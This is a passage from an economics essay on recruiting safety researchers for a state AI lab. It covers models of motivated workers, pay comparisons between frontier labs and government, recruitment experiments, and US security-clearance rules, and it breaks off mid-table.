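Suppose the sacrifice is 30. If she is the only candidate, she applies whenever V is at least 30. If she is one of ten candidates whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the cut-off rises to about 80. Candidates with values between 30 and 80 free-ride: they would take the job if nobody else could, but they leave it to others. All ten stay away more than a tenth of the time, which leaves the post empty.

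Safety research is closer to the other version of the model, in which the employer pays a fixed wage and cannot check the work. This attracts people who intend to do nothing. Let σ be the chance that, if she stays away, whoever gets the job does it properly, and let V now be the value to her of work done properly rather than not at all. Candidates then follow two rules:

- Someone who would do the work applies if V is at least (cost of effort − pay) / (1 − σ).
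- Someone who would shirk applies if V is no more than pay / σ.

People between the two cut-offs stay away. Some of them would have done the work but leave it to others. The rest would have shirked, but they care just enough that they don't want to displace someone better.

If an employer can check the work, a large pool of candidates makes it nearly certain that somebody suitable will apply, so conscientious candidates can free-ride by leaving the job to others. If the employer can't check, a large pool still contains many shirkers, and the risk that one of them gets the job doesn't fall as the pool grows. That risk gives conscientious candidates a reason to apply. If enough shirkers apply, everyone who would do the work applies too, so none of them free-rides.

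Higher pay can bring this about and still lower expected output. Suppose the effort costs 50 and candidates value the work at between 0 and 100. Sixty percent of them value it at less than 50, so they would shirk if hired, and the other 40% would work. Within each group, values are spread evenly. In a large pool, Francois's rules give these results:

| Pay | Apply and would work | Apply and would shirk | Chance that the person hired does the work |
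|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% of candidates | 27% of candidates | 45% |
| 20 | 40% of candidates | 60% of candidates | 40% |

At pay of 10, people who value the work at between 50 and about 73 free-ride. At 20 all of them apply, but the raise more than doubles the number of shirkers and not quite doubles the number of workers. If 60% of the candidates would work and 40% would shirk, the same raise would increase the chance of good work from 53% to 57%. The model therefore gives no general rule about pay, because the result depends on how many people of each kind a raise brings in. A review by IZA World of Labor reports that higher pay in the public sector has attracted more productive staff without harming their motivation, which counts against treating the case where a raise makes good work less likely as the normal one.

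Francois also shows that paying only for good work can backfire, even when employers can check work perfectly and at no cost. In an example with 20 candidates, expected output is 0.84 with such pay and 0.88 with a flat wage. Checking removes the shirkers, which takes away much of a caring person's reason to apply. The example depends on candidates thinking that an empty post is almost as good as a well-filled one and far better than a badly filled one. When output is valuable enough, performance pay does better. Francois concedes that we shouldn't expect real employers to avoid performance pay for this reason alone.

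### Whether a replacement would do as well

A researcher can also use the rule for conscientious candidates to decide whether a particular job is worth taking. Suppose good work is worth 100 to her and taking the job costs her 30 in pay. If she declines, someone else will do the job equally well with probability σ. By accepting, she adds 100 × (1 − σ), which exceeds 30 only if σ is below 0.7.

For a junior post with hundreds of able applicants, σ might be 0.9, so she would add 10 and give up 30. For a post that involves running a testing programme alone, σ might be 0.4, and she would add 60. She should also count what she would contribute by staying in her present job. If she contributes 25 there that nobody else would, the new job has to add more than 55, so σ must be below 0.45.

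Safety researchers have much the same argument about whether to join labs whose aims they doubt. Those in favour say that the lab will build its models anyway, and that the safety job should go to someone willing to raise the alarm. They are claiming that σ is low. Those against reply that a good safety researcher also makes the lab's models more useful, improves its reputation, and may come to share its outlook.

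The chance that someone else would fill the post reduces both the harm and the good she does by taking it. Suppose she counts the harm from speeding up a dangerous model as a loss of 60, and anyone else in the post would cause a loss of 50. Her joining then adds a loss of only 10, so σ has to be below 0.6 instead of 0.7. It would be inconsistent to say "someone else would have built it" about the harm while assuming that nobody else would have done the safety work, unless likely replacements are as good at building models but worse at making them safe.

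This calculation applies only to people who care about outcomes. Others care about what they themselves do, which *Pro-social Motivation and the Delivery of Social Services* (Francois and Vlassopoulos, 2008) calls "action-oriented" altruism. A researcher who does not want to take part in a race to build dangerous AI is unlikely to join just because someone else would if she didn't. Many refusals of military work are also based on not wanting to take part.

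Among people who do care about outcomes, replaceability works against the sorting that Besley and Ghatak predict, because the more researchers boycott a lab, the more reason these people have to join it. If most safety researchers boycott a state lab they distrust, its remaining applicants will probably be careless, and σ might fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The next conscientious researcher to join would then add 50 instead of 20, which would justify the sacrifice of 30.

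But the pay cut is worthwhile only if she can change something once she is inside. If a director can overrule every finding, good work there may be worth only 25 to her, which is too little to justify the cut even if nobody else applied.

Approaching researchers individually may reduce free-riding. Francois contrasts job advertisements with Engers and Gans's model of how journal editors request reviews. An editor approaches one person at a time, and if the fee is low, that person can guess that the next one will probably refuse. A state lab could make a similar appeal by approaching a particular researcher and explaining how few others could do the job. A private lab could do the same, so this doesn't depend on public ownership.

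### What the lab does with the extra effort

The employer's legal form plays no role in *Making a Difference*, but it does in Francois's earlier paper, *Not-for-profit Provision of Public Services*. Care workers often do more than their job description requires because they want patients or children to be better looked after. An owner can respond by cutting costs elsewhere, for example by employing fewer staff, which turns the extra effort into profit. Francois argues that nonprofit status reassures workers by committing the firm not to do this.

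Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) likewise treat nonprofit status as a way for an entrepreneur to commit to weaker profit incentives, so the commitment doesn't require a government. In their account, it is only partial because managers can still take some of the surplus as perks.

Suppose a safety researcher works through several weekends and cuts the time needed for an evaluation from eight weeks to four. The lab can use the spare month to run more tests or to release the model earlier. She values her lost weekends at 12 and the additional safety at 20 if the lab keeps the original release date. If the lab uses half of the improvement to release earlier, the remaining safety benefit is worth only 10 to her, less than the weekends she gave up. She stops making the extra effort once the lab uses more than 40% of the improvement this way.

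A private lab uses the time its staff save to release a model earlier and earn revenue. A state lab has no shareholders, but it also has a reason to finish early if its purpose is to reach advanced AI before a rival country. Its director may gain a promotion, a larger budget or a place in history by doing so. For a researcher who wanted a safer model, it makes little difference whether the time she saved went toward sales or a military lead. She may prefer sales if she thinks the lead will provoke a rival into taking more risks. If she thinks the lead makes the world safer, she may work harder than she would for a company.

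A director who badly wants to win the race also recreates the problem of an owner who would finish the job if the researcher did not. Even without a share in the profits, such a director will pay to complete any test that is holding up deployment, so a researcher can leave that work to others. The director may have no interest in tests that would only delay deployment. If so, the researcher's effort matters most on those tests, provided that the director lets her run them and acts on the results.

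If the public held a minority stake, or even the half that Senator Sanders proposes, private owners would still gain from every month saved. Running the companies' research as a national laboratory, as Schneier and Sanders propose, would remove those owners. The laboratory would also need a rule against shortening the testing period whenever researchers worked faster, to persuade them that their extra effort would go into safety. A private lab could adopt the same rule, but its investors would have more reason to get rid of it.

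## Pay, and whom low pay selects

A rule that reserved saved time for testing would protect a researcher's effort, but she would still have to accept the state lab's salary. An experienced researcher at an American frontier lab in 2026 would give up about a million dollars a year by moving to the ordinary federal pay scale.

### The size of the gap

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), a job advert from March, lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000. OpenAI's undated advert for a similar job, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, lists $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the companies' models, pays up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. As a nonprofit, METR has no shares to offer on top of the salary.

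At the companies, salary is a smaller part of pay than stock. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to figures Kabir (2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*) took from the company's prospectus. Stock was the largest item (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*), and *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts it at $1.07 billion. At that rate, with 5,300 employees, Anthropic spends about $800,000 per employee per year on stock and about $475,000 on salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. These averages cover everyone from office managers to research directors, so an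 experienced researcher probably gets more.

The press reported much larger figures when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, calculated that its employees held about $232 billion of stock at the offer price, or $44 million each on average. Someone joining now cannot expect the same, because that wealth built up over years in which the company's value rose sharply, and at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more pull the average up.

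American government pay is much lower. The General Schedule, which covers most white-collar federal staff, stops at $197,200 in the Office of Personnel Management's 2026 tables. An agency can get permission to pay more for a critical post, usually up to $253,100, and going higher requires the president's approval. The law allows 800 critical posts of this kind across the government. Some science agencies have special pay authorities with their own limits, and the contractors that run the national laboratories set their own pay scales.

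Britain's AI Security Institute uses allowances to pay staff more than civil-service pay bands permit. When the institute launched in 2023, its adverts offered £85,000 to £135,000, and The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* described one post with a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of up to £80,290. The institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, offered £65,000 to £145,000, with an allowance slightly larger than the base salary at the top level. The maximum has risen by about 7% since the launch, while AI researchers' pay has grown exceptionally fast.

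| Employer | Salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment research | $350,000–$500,000 | About $800,000 a year on average across all staff |
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 | $1.5 million on average across all staff in 2025 |
| METR | Up to $503,000 | None |
| US government, General Schedule | Up to $197,200 | None |
| US government, critical posts | Usually up to $253,100 | None |
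| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | None |

Suppose a mid-career researcher at Anthropic earns a salary of $425,000, the middle of the advertised range, and receives the average amount of stock, for a total of about $1,225,000 a year. If she moved to a government job at the top of the General Schedule, she would give up $228,000 in salary and $800,000 in stock, or $1,028,000 a year before tax. A critical post would reduce the loss by only $56,000. Even if Anthropic's shares became worthless, she would still give up the $228,000 in salary by moving to the General Schedule job.

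An undated Anthropic advert for a research post in London lists a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000, plus equity. The institute expected to fill its June post at £85,000 to £95,000, or at £105,000 to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate. Even an exceptional candidate who chose the institute would give up about £150,000 in salary and all of the equity. The institute's pension is generous, with a contribution of 28.97% of base salary, but only £58,040 of the pay at that level counts as base salary, so the contribution is worth about £17,000.

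To close the American pay gap, Congress would have to change the pay rules as well as provide a larger budget. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that keeping hundreds of AI security specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. At least for a state lab, the ceilings are a bigger obstacle than the expense. Paying 200 researchers $1,225,000 each would cost $245 million a year, about a seventh of what Anthropic spends on its staff in a quarter. A government that could afford a frontier lab's computers could also afford those salaries.

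Conflict-of-interest rules add to the cost of joining the government for researchers who own shares. An official generally may not work on matters that affect her investments, and a state lab's safety findings could easily move the price of a private lab's stock, so she might have to sell her shares. Anthropic let ordinary employees sell 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after its 2026 results, so a researcher who wanted to join the government at once could not have sold everything. LawAI found that these rules put people off short government appointments in particular, because few people want to give up their stake for a few months' work. The rules would matter less to someone planning to stay for a decade.

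### Low pay as a test of motivation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has the opposite worry that people are joining for the wrong reasons, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in August. Interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Fortune (2026) found an anonymous forum post in which one candidate admitted answering that this would not make them happy. But the question is now public, so candidates who care only about money can prepare the answer the company wants to hear.

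Low pay is harder to fake one's way past. In *The Economics of Vocation* (2005), Anthony Heyes argued that a badly paid nurse may be a good nurse, because someone with no sense of vocation would not take the job. Josse Delfgaauw and Robert Dur made a similar argument about employers in general in *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation* (2007). If a worker could earn ū elsewhere and would give up m in pay to work for this employer's mission, she accepts any wage w for which

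w ≥ ū − m.

The right-hand side is her reservation wage, the lowest pay she would accept, which falls as her motivation rises. Suppose several junior researchers could each earn $300,000 at a company. A state lab that offers $200,000 gets only those who would give up at least $100,000 for its mission. If it raises the offer to $250,000, it also gets those who would give up $50,000 but not $100,000. More people accept, but their average motivation is lower. An employer that cannot observe m therefore has to trade off the number of posts it fills against the average motivation of the people it hires.

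This works as a test of motivation only when candidates have similar outside options. A candidate's reservation wage is low if her motivation m is large, but also if her outside option ū is small. At a salary of $197,200, the lab could hire the mid-career researcher from Anthropic only if she would give up more than a million dollars a year for its mission. It could also hire someone with no interest in the mission whose best other offer is $180,000. Both would accept the same contract, so the lab could not tell from an acceptance which kind of candidate it had hired.

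This problem gets worse as the pay gap widens. Heyes was writing about nurses, whose alternative jobs pay fairly similar amounts. AI researchers' outside options range from a university salary to extremely high pay. A federal lab on the General Schedule would select partly for devotion and partly for lack of a better offer, and it could not tell from pay alone how much of each it was selecting for.

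A motivated researcher might also refuse low pay because she could stay at a company and give her extra earnings to safety work. The $1,028,000 she would lose by moving would pay for two people at METR's top salary, ignoring tax. If she thinks two evaluators would do more good than she would at the state lab, her concern for safety is a reason to keep the higher salary. But METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says that METR can raise the money it needs and is short of people. A donation that cannot hire anyone is worth much less than the researcher's own work.

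### When low pay also loses the able

Whether a low-paying employer ends up with less able staff depends on how motivation varies with ability. Barigozzi and Burani's *Competition and Screening with Motivated Workers* models two employers, one with a mission and one without, which compete for workers whose ability and motivation they cannot see. Workers who share the mission enjoy contributing to it, and the more they contribute, the more they enjoy it. When neither employer is efficient enough to attract everyone, motivated workers of every ability go to the employer with the mission, and the rest go to the other.

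A simplified example shows why. Suppose a unit of good research is worth 10 to a company and 8 to a state lab, and a motivated researcher would give up 3 in pay to do that unit for the state. An able researcher produces ten units and a less able one produces five. Each employer can pay up to what the work is worth to it:

| Motivated researcher | Best company pay | Best state pay | Value she puts on the mission | Total at the state lab |
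|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 100 | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Less able | 50 | 40 | 15 | 55 |

Both researchers prefer the state lab. The company pays 2 more per unit, but the mission is worth 3 per unit to them, so they make the same choice regardless of the number of units. If they didn't value the mission, both would prefer the company. The able researcher gives up 20 in pay to work at the state lab, and the less able one gives up 10. Barigozzi and Burani likewise find that the pay penalty rises with ability, which fits studies of the gap between public and private pay. They conclude that a low-paying employer's staff may well be as able as anyone else's.

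The pay penalty in their model comes mainly from the ordinary employer being more productive. If both employers had the same technology, a motivated worker would earn more at the one with the mission, because she would work harder there. A new state lab with fewer computers and weaker models than its rivals would resemble the case where the employer with the mission is less productive and pays less.

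The result also depends on motivation growing with the worker's contribution. Some people like being public servants regardless of how much they contribute. Suppose both researchers in the example put a fixed value of 15 on working for the state. The less able one still joins the state lab, because 40 plus 15 is more than the company's 50, but the able one takes the company's 100 because she would get only 95 at the state lab. The model in *Managerial Talent, Motivation, and Self-Selection into Public Management* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2010) leads to the same conclusion. The private sector gets the more productive managers if motivation is independent of output, whereas ability does not affect the choice of sector if motivation is tied to output.

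Safety researchers are probably motivated both by what they can achieve and by whom they work for. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe cares how much she contributes, so she would find a job more attractive if she were good at it, while someone who likes the idea of public service, or dislikes working for shareholders, would be content with any job at a state lab. A lab should therefore lose fewer of its best researchers if it appeals to their wish to achieve something, for instance by giving them more computing power and more say over releases, than if it appeals to patriotism alone.

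A pay ceiling can drive out able researchers even if their motivation grows with their contribution. If the state lab in the example cannot pay anyone more than 50, the less able researcher is unaffected, but the able one gets 50 in pay and 30 from the mission, which is 20 less than the company offers. In Barigozzi and Burani's model, the employer with the mission pays able staff less than its rival does but more than it pays its other staff. A single civil-service pay scale with a low maximum does not allow that higher pay.

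The same thing could happen to a nationalised company under the civil-service pay that Schneier and Sanders propose. The best researchers would lose most of their income, while those with ordinary skills would lose only some, so the best would have the strongest reason to leave if rivals were still hiring.

In Barigozzi and Burani's model, an employer with a mission gets more able staff than its rival if motivated people tend to be more able, and less able staff if they tend to be less able. Nobody has published a good measurement of how ability and motivation are related among AI researchers. Before companies paid so much, some very able people went into safety research because they were worried about AI. OpenAI's advert now invites applicants who have never worked on safety, so ability and concern about AI may be less closely linked among new recruits than among the founders of the field.

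### The dedicated and the lazy

Delfgaauw and Dur's best-known result is less favorable to public employers. In *Incentives and Workers' Motivation in the Public Sector* (2008), they model workers who differ in how lazy they are and how much they enjoy public service. Private firms compete for workers and pay them for what they produce. A public agency has to produce a certain amount at the lowest cost.

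Suppose first that the agency cannot check effort and pays everyone the same. Consider three people, and count what each gains from a job after subtracting how unpleasant the work is. A diligent person gains 50 from a private job. A lazy person, who produces less there and earns less, gains 25. A dedicated person is as diligent as the first and would also gain 50 privately, but she works hard in public service because she enjoys it, which adds 18 to her salary there. At different salaries, they choose as follows:

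| Flat public salary | Lazy person gains | Diligent person gains | Dedicated person gains | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 58 | Lazy and dedicated |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 48 | Lazy only |

At a salary of 40, the agency attracts both the best and the worst candidates. Diligent people who don't care about public service stay in the private sector. A salary cut meant to keep only the committed would instead drive them out, because they have better private jobs to go back to.

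If the agency can check effort, it can keep lazy people out by requiring a reasonable amount of work. Delfgaauw and Dur show that it may still choose to hire some of them. An agency that needs a lot of output hires all the dedicated workers and the laziest ones, on different contracts. The dedicated workers earn more than they would in the private sector and work harder. The laziest earn less and do less, and they are cheap to hire because private firms offer them little. Delfgaauw and Dur add that public workers need not be lazier than private ones on average.

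This agency only wants to produce its output cheaply. A state lab hiring a few hundred researchers for difficult work would save little, if any, money by deliberately employing unproductive ones. The version without checks on effort is a better guide to safety research, where laziness is hard to spot. A company may also take a while to notice someone who does little, but it can dismiss her more easily than a state lab can dismiss a civil servant.

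A lazy person will choose the state lab only if she expects to earn more there than at a private one. If she is skilled enough to pass an interview at a frontier lab, she could do little there too while collecting a company's salary and shares. The state lab would attract her only if the company were much better at noticing her idleness. At current pay, then, talented but idle people will mostly prefer the companies. A low-paying state lab is more likely to attract people who work slowly because they lack the ability to work faster.

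### Three recruitment experiments

Theory does not settle whether higher pay attracts better staff. Three teams of economists tested this in hiring for real jobs by varying what applicants heard about the rewards.

In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi report an experiment with a Mexican government programme that was hiring about 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. Recruiters advertised the job at 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others, chosen at random. The higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQ scores, more suitable personalities and higher previous earnings. These applicants also scored higher on a standard questionnaire about public service motivation, so the higher wage did not put off public-spirited people. People offered the job at the higher wage were more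 likely to accept it, and the results imply that a 1% rise in pay brings in about 2% more workers.

Applicants filled in the questionnaire as part of applying for a government job, so some may have exaggerated their public spirit. Exaggeration would explain the difference between the two groups only if applicants offered the higher wage exaggerated more, which is possible, since they had more to gain. The experiment also stopped at hiring, so it doesn't show whether the better-paid recruits did better work.

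In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee followed recruits into the job. The Zambian government was recruiting for a new community health worker post in 48 districts. Recruitment posters stressed gaining skills and building a career in half the districts and service to the community in the rest. The pay, the job and the real career prospects were the same everywhere. About 1,800 people applied for roughly 300 places.

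The career posters did attract applicants who cared less about helping others on average, as critics of high rewards would predict. But the less public-spirited applicants they added were mostly weak candidates, and the selection panels rejected them. The strong candidates the posters attracted cared about others as much as strong candidates elsewhere. They also became better health workers, making 29% more home visits, and child malnutrition fell by 25% in the areas they served.

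Erika Deserranno got a more worrying result in *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019). BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting health promoters in about 300 villages in rural Uganda, where the job was new. Candidates heard that they could expect low, medium or high earnings from the same work, depending on their village. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants and made the post easier to fill, but they also led people to think that the job did less good for the community. This discouraged the most public-spirited candidates from applying, even though such people stayed longest and performed best when hired.

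Differences between the experiments could explain this. The Ugandan candidates had to guess what a health promoter was, and they took high earnings as a sign that the job was about selling things. In Zambia, both sets of posters described a government health job, so talk of a career did not suggest that the work was commercial. The Zambian panels also had about six applicants to choose from for each place, and they preferred able ones. If an employer can choose like this, it matters little that a better offer also attracts weak and selfish people, but otherwise any of those extra applicants may get the job.

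The numbers from all three jobs are hard to apply to AI research. The higher Mexican wage was a third above the lower one, and both were respectable local wages, but a federal salary is about a sixth of what the mid-career researcher earns. If the Mexican response to pay held for her profession, a federal lab could double its recruits by paying about $279,000 instead of $197,200. She would still be taking a pay cut of more than three quarters, and it is hard to believe that many more people would accept because the cut was slightly smaller. The health workers also did work that others could count, such as visits and meetings, so a panel that misjudged a recruit would soon find out, whereas a government lab might not find out for years.

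Deserranno's result may carry over best. A new state lab would be an unfamiliar employer with a disputed purpose, so candidates would judge it partly by its pay. High pay would not necessarily suggest the wrong mission, because AI researchers would compare the lab with Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas the Ugandan villagers compared the job with volunteering. To the researchers, a salary of $600,000 would look ordinary, and $150,000 might suggest that the government did not take safety seriously. A large bonus for finishing models early would be a much clearer sign of the wrong mission.

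### What a pay rise would do

Suppose half the researchers a state lab could hire are able and can earn $1.2 million at a company, while the other half are less able and can earn $220,000. Half of each kind care about the lab's mission, which makes four equally large groups. The motivated but less able would give up $100,000 a year to work at the lab. The motivated and able would give up more, but nobody knows how much, so the table gives two possibilities. The lab cannot tell the groups apart and hires at random from those who accept.

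| Salary | If the able and motivated would give up $1.05 million | If they would give up $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 50% able, all motivated | None able, all motivated |
| $253,000 | 33% able, 67% motivated | None able, 50% motivated |
| $650,000 | 33% able, 67% motivated | 33% able, 67% motivated |
| Over $1.2 million | 50% able, 50% motivated | 50% able, 50% motivated |

A small pay rise makes applicants less able and less committed to the mission on average. Moving from roughly the top of the General Schedule to the limit for critical posts adds only people who are less able and don't care about the mission, because their other job options are the easiest to beat. Barigozzi and Burani mention two related studies, by Barigozzi and others, in which raising a flat wage can lower both the average vocation and the average productivity of applicants. A government that raised its pay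 ceiling by a quarter and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that higher pay doesn't help.

A large raise is worthwhile in the right-hand column, because $650,000 attracts able and motivated researchers for the first time. In the left-hand column they already join for less, so paying everyone $650,000 would waste a great deal of money. Whether a large raise makes sense therefore depends largely on how big a pay cut the best safety researchers would accept.

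Some researchers accept large pay cuts. The AI Security Institute says that its technical staff include people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and its published pay bands stop at £145,000. The institute also offers access to models before release and opportunities to publish, so the pay cut is not a pure measure of devotion to the mission. It had only about 50 technical staff in the 2025 count, so a few dozen people willing to give up several hundred thousand pounds a year would be enough. A frontier lab would need far more, and the next hundred would presumably be less willing to take such a cut than the first fifty.

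METR's hiring difficulties support the same conclusion. It has 35 staff and a mission that many safety researchers admire, and its salaries match those at the frontier labs, yet it cannot find enough people. Barnes blames a shortage of talent, but some candidates may also be turning METR down because it can't offer the $800,000 or more in yearly stock that they could get at a frontier lab. If Barnes is right, a state lab that paid more would mostly hire evaluators away from METR and researchers away from the institute. The public would gain only if those people could do more at the state lab than in their current jobs.

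The table also assumes that the lab cannot recognise ability, but real employers can, at least roughly. The institute's candidates go through a technical assessment and a research interview, and many researchers have published work that others can judge. If the lab in the right-hand column paid $650,000 and hired only able people, its staff would all be motivated too, because able researchers who don't care about the mission would still prefer $1.2 million. This is close to what happened in Zambia, where panels picked the able applicants without losing public spirit. The lab would start hiring unmotivated researchers only if it matched the companies' offers in full.

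The best salary for a senior safety researcher is probably well above today's federal ceiling and well below what she now earns at a private lab. Commitment to the mission would make up the difference, and the lower salary would deter people who come only for the money. The case for raising junior pay is much weaker, because applicants are plentiful and their outside offers are smaller, so a big increase would mainly add people who care less about the mission. A civil-service scale tends to do the reverse, offering decent pay at the bottom and very little more at the top.

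A government could also look for researchers who are already wealthy. An early Anthropic employee worth $100 million who forgoes a year's pay of $1 million gives up about 1% of her wealth. Unlike the workers in Besley and Ghatak's model, who have no wealth, she hardly needs the income, so her choice is mainly about how to spend her time. The share sale has created hundreds of such people, many with the experience a new lab would lack.

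The same wealth makes them harder to keep. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year despite a pay package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Someone who does not need her salary can leave whenever the work disappoints her, or start an organisation. After the share sale, Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Amodei wants new recruits, too, to care about more than money. A state lab would be looking for the same people, but Anthropic can also pay them well.

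## Security clearances and who is eligible at all

A researcher who would accept a government lab's salary may still be ineligible for the job. If the lab does classified work, she needs a security clearance, and only American citizens can get an ordinary one. The models of mission and pay describe choices among jobs that are open to her, so they apply only after the vetting rules have determined which jobs those are.

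### How an American clearance works

Nobody can get a clearance just in the hope of a job later. A federal agency has to sponsor the applicant, and the same agency makes the final decision (Congressional Research Service, 2023). *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) describes up to six steps, starting with a conditional job offer and sponsorship.

The researcher then fills in a questionnaire on subjects including her foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and police record. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the government's background checks. According to its *Investigations & Clearance Process*, she also signs releases so that investigators can obtain records, and gives fingerprints if this is her first investigation. After an initial screening, she may get an interim clearance.

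The next step is an investigation. LawAI notes that, for the higher clearances, investigators interview the applicant's family, friends, neighbours, current employer and colleagues. A researcher at a private lab who applies to a state lab may therefore have to tell her employer that she is applying months before she can be sure of the new job.

An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance, using 13 published guidelines on subjects that include allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol and the handling of protected information. Very few facts disqualify anyone automatically, because the adjudicator has to weigh the applicant's whole history. Most agencies don't use a polygraph, but some intelligence and law enforcement agencies do, and they may add a medical or psychological examination. Access to the most sensitive intelligence requires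 a further approval on top of a Top Secret clearance.

A researcher who is granted a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement, which also limits what she can publish. Computers search official records about her for as long as she holds the clearance, and she has to report certain changes in her life.

The latest averages for contractors' staff, which ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers, took from a DCSA briefing, are long:

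| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Government-wide figures look better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says the whole process took an average of 148 days for the most sensitive positions in early 2026, against a target of 75. But that average excludes the slowest tenth of cases, and ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits. An AI researcher who has studied abroad and has co-authors in four countries will probably take longer to vet than a recruit straight out of school.

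The trend is mixed. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that initial Top Secret cases took increasingly long between fiscal 2022 and 2025. The council's figure has since fallen from 220 days to 148, but DCSA's backlog of pending cases has started to grow again. DiMolfetta reported in September that the federal cybersecurity agency, which competes for some of the same people as a state lab would, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, according to its chief (2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). DCSA is also using AI to make small decisions that then go to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That should help with the records, but more than half of the 243 days is spent on adjudication, which starts after the investigation ends.

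### Citizenship, foreign ties and drugs

Citizenship is the strictest requirement. A British researcher with a green card and ten years at a lab in San Francisco cannot get an ordinary clearance at any level.

The rules for citizens with foreign connections are more flexible than many people think. Walsh and colleagues stress that there is no blacklist of countries and that dual citizens can hold clearances. Since 2017 the government-wide standards have not required them to give up a foreign passport, though individual agencies can add their own rules. Adjudicators consider whether a foreign government could pressure an applicant, for example through a parent in Shanghai or a flat in Moscow. Applicants have to list every foreigner with whom they have close or continuing contact, which could be a long list for someone in a field as international as AI safety.

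Drug use matters more in San Francisco than in most places. Current use of illegal drugs is generally disqualifying, and marijuana counts even where state law allows it. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved medical marijuana to a less restricted legal category, but Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants?* (2026), a law firm's note, concluded that the change makes no practical difference to clearance holders. Past marijuana use is relevant but not decisive under a 2021 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence, which the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals summarised in a 2026 decision. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others disregard anything more than a few years old. Lying about drug use on the form usually hurts an applicant more than the use itself.

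Unlike the United States, Britain does not generally require citizenship for a clearance, though it reserves some posts for British nationals. Its Security Check covers regular access to secret material. Developed Vetting covers top secret material and adds a long interview and a closer look at the applicant's finances. Applicants normally need to have lived in Britain for about five years for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. A German who has worked in London for six years could therefore pass a Security Check but could not apply for an American clearance.

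### Where the researchers come from

How much the citizenship rule limits a lab's hiring depends on how many of its candidates are citizens, which the available data don't measure directly. The usual source is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, its compilers used LinkedIn and personal websites to find the degrees and employers of researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The country of the first degree serves as a rough proxy for origin.

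KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) gives a higher figure, "nearly 50%", but it covers top researchers worldwide, including those who work in China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes one anonymous senior researcher, who estimated the foreign-born share at the frontier labs at "well over 50%".

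None of these figures measures citizenship. Someone who left Tsinghua University for an American doctorate in 2005 may have been an American citizen for years, while a Canadian with a degree from MIT counts as American in the data but is ineligible for a clearance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up the tracker's sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of the 100 Chinese researchers in it who worked at American organisations in 2019, 87 were still in the United States in 2025. People who stay that long have had time to naturalise, but the queues for green cards are long and the study did not check citizenship. The study also found signs that fewer talented Chinese researchers now come to the United States.

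These figures also cover AI research in general, and safety researchers may be quite different. Headcounts of the safety field list employers, not nationalities. The field has unusually large centres in Britain, which would lower the share of American citizens, but it also recruits heavily through nonprofits in California, whose staff could include a larger or smaller share of Americans than a big company's research division. I would not estimate the safety field's figure from the 38%, and a government should not either, since it could get the number from the main employers in an afternoon.

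### How many people are left

A simple product shows how the rules shrink the pool:

reachable pool = candidates × share eligible × share cleared × share willing to wait.

The September 2025 count found 620 technical safety staff. If we assume that 40% of them are American citizens, 85% of those citizens would get a clearance, and 60% of that group would wait eight months for it, an American state lab could hire about 126 people worldwide. This estimate doesn't account for whether they would want the job.

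| Case | Eligible | Cleared | Willing to wait | Reachable pool |
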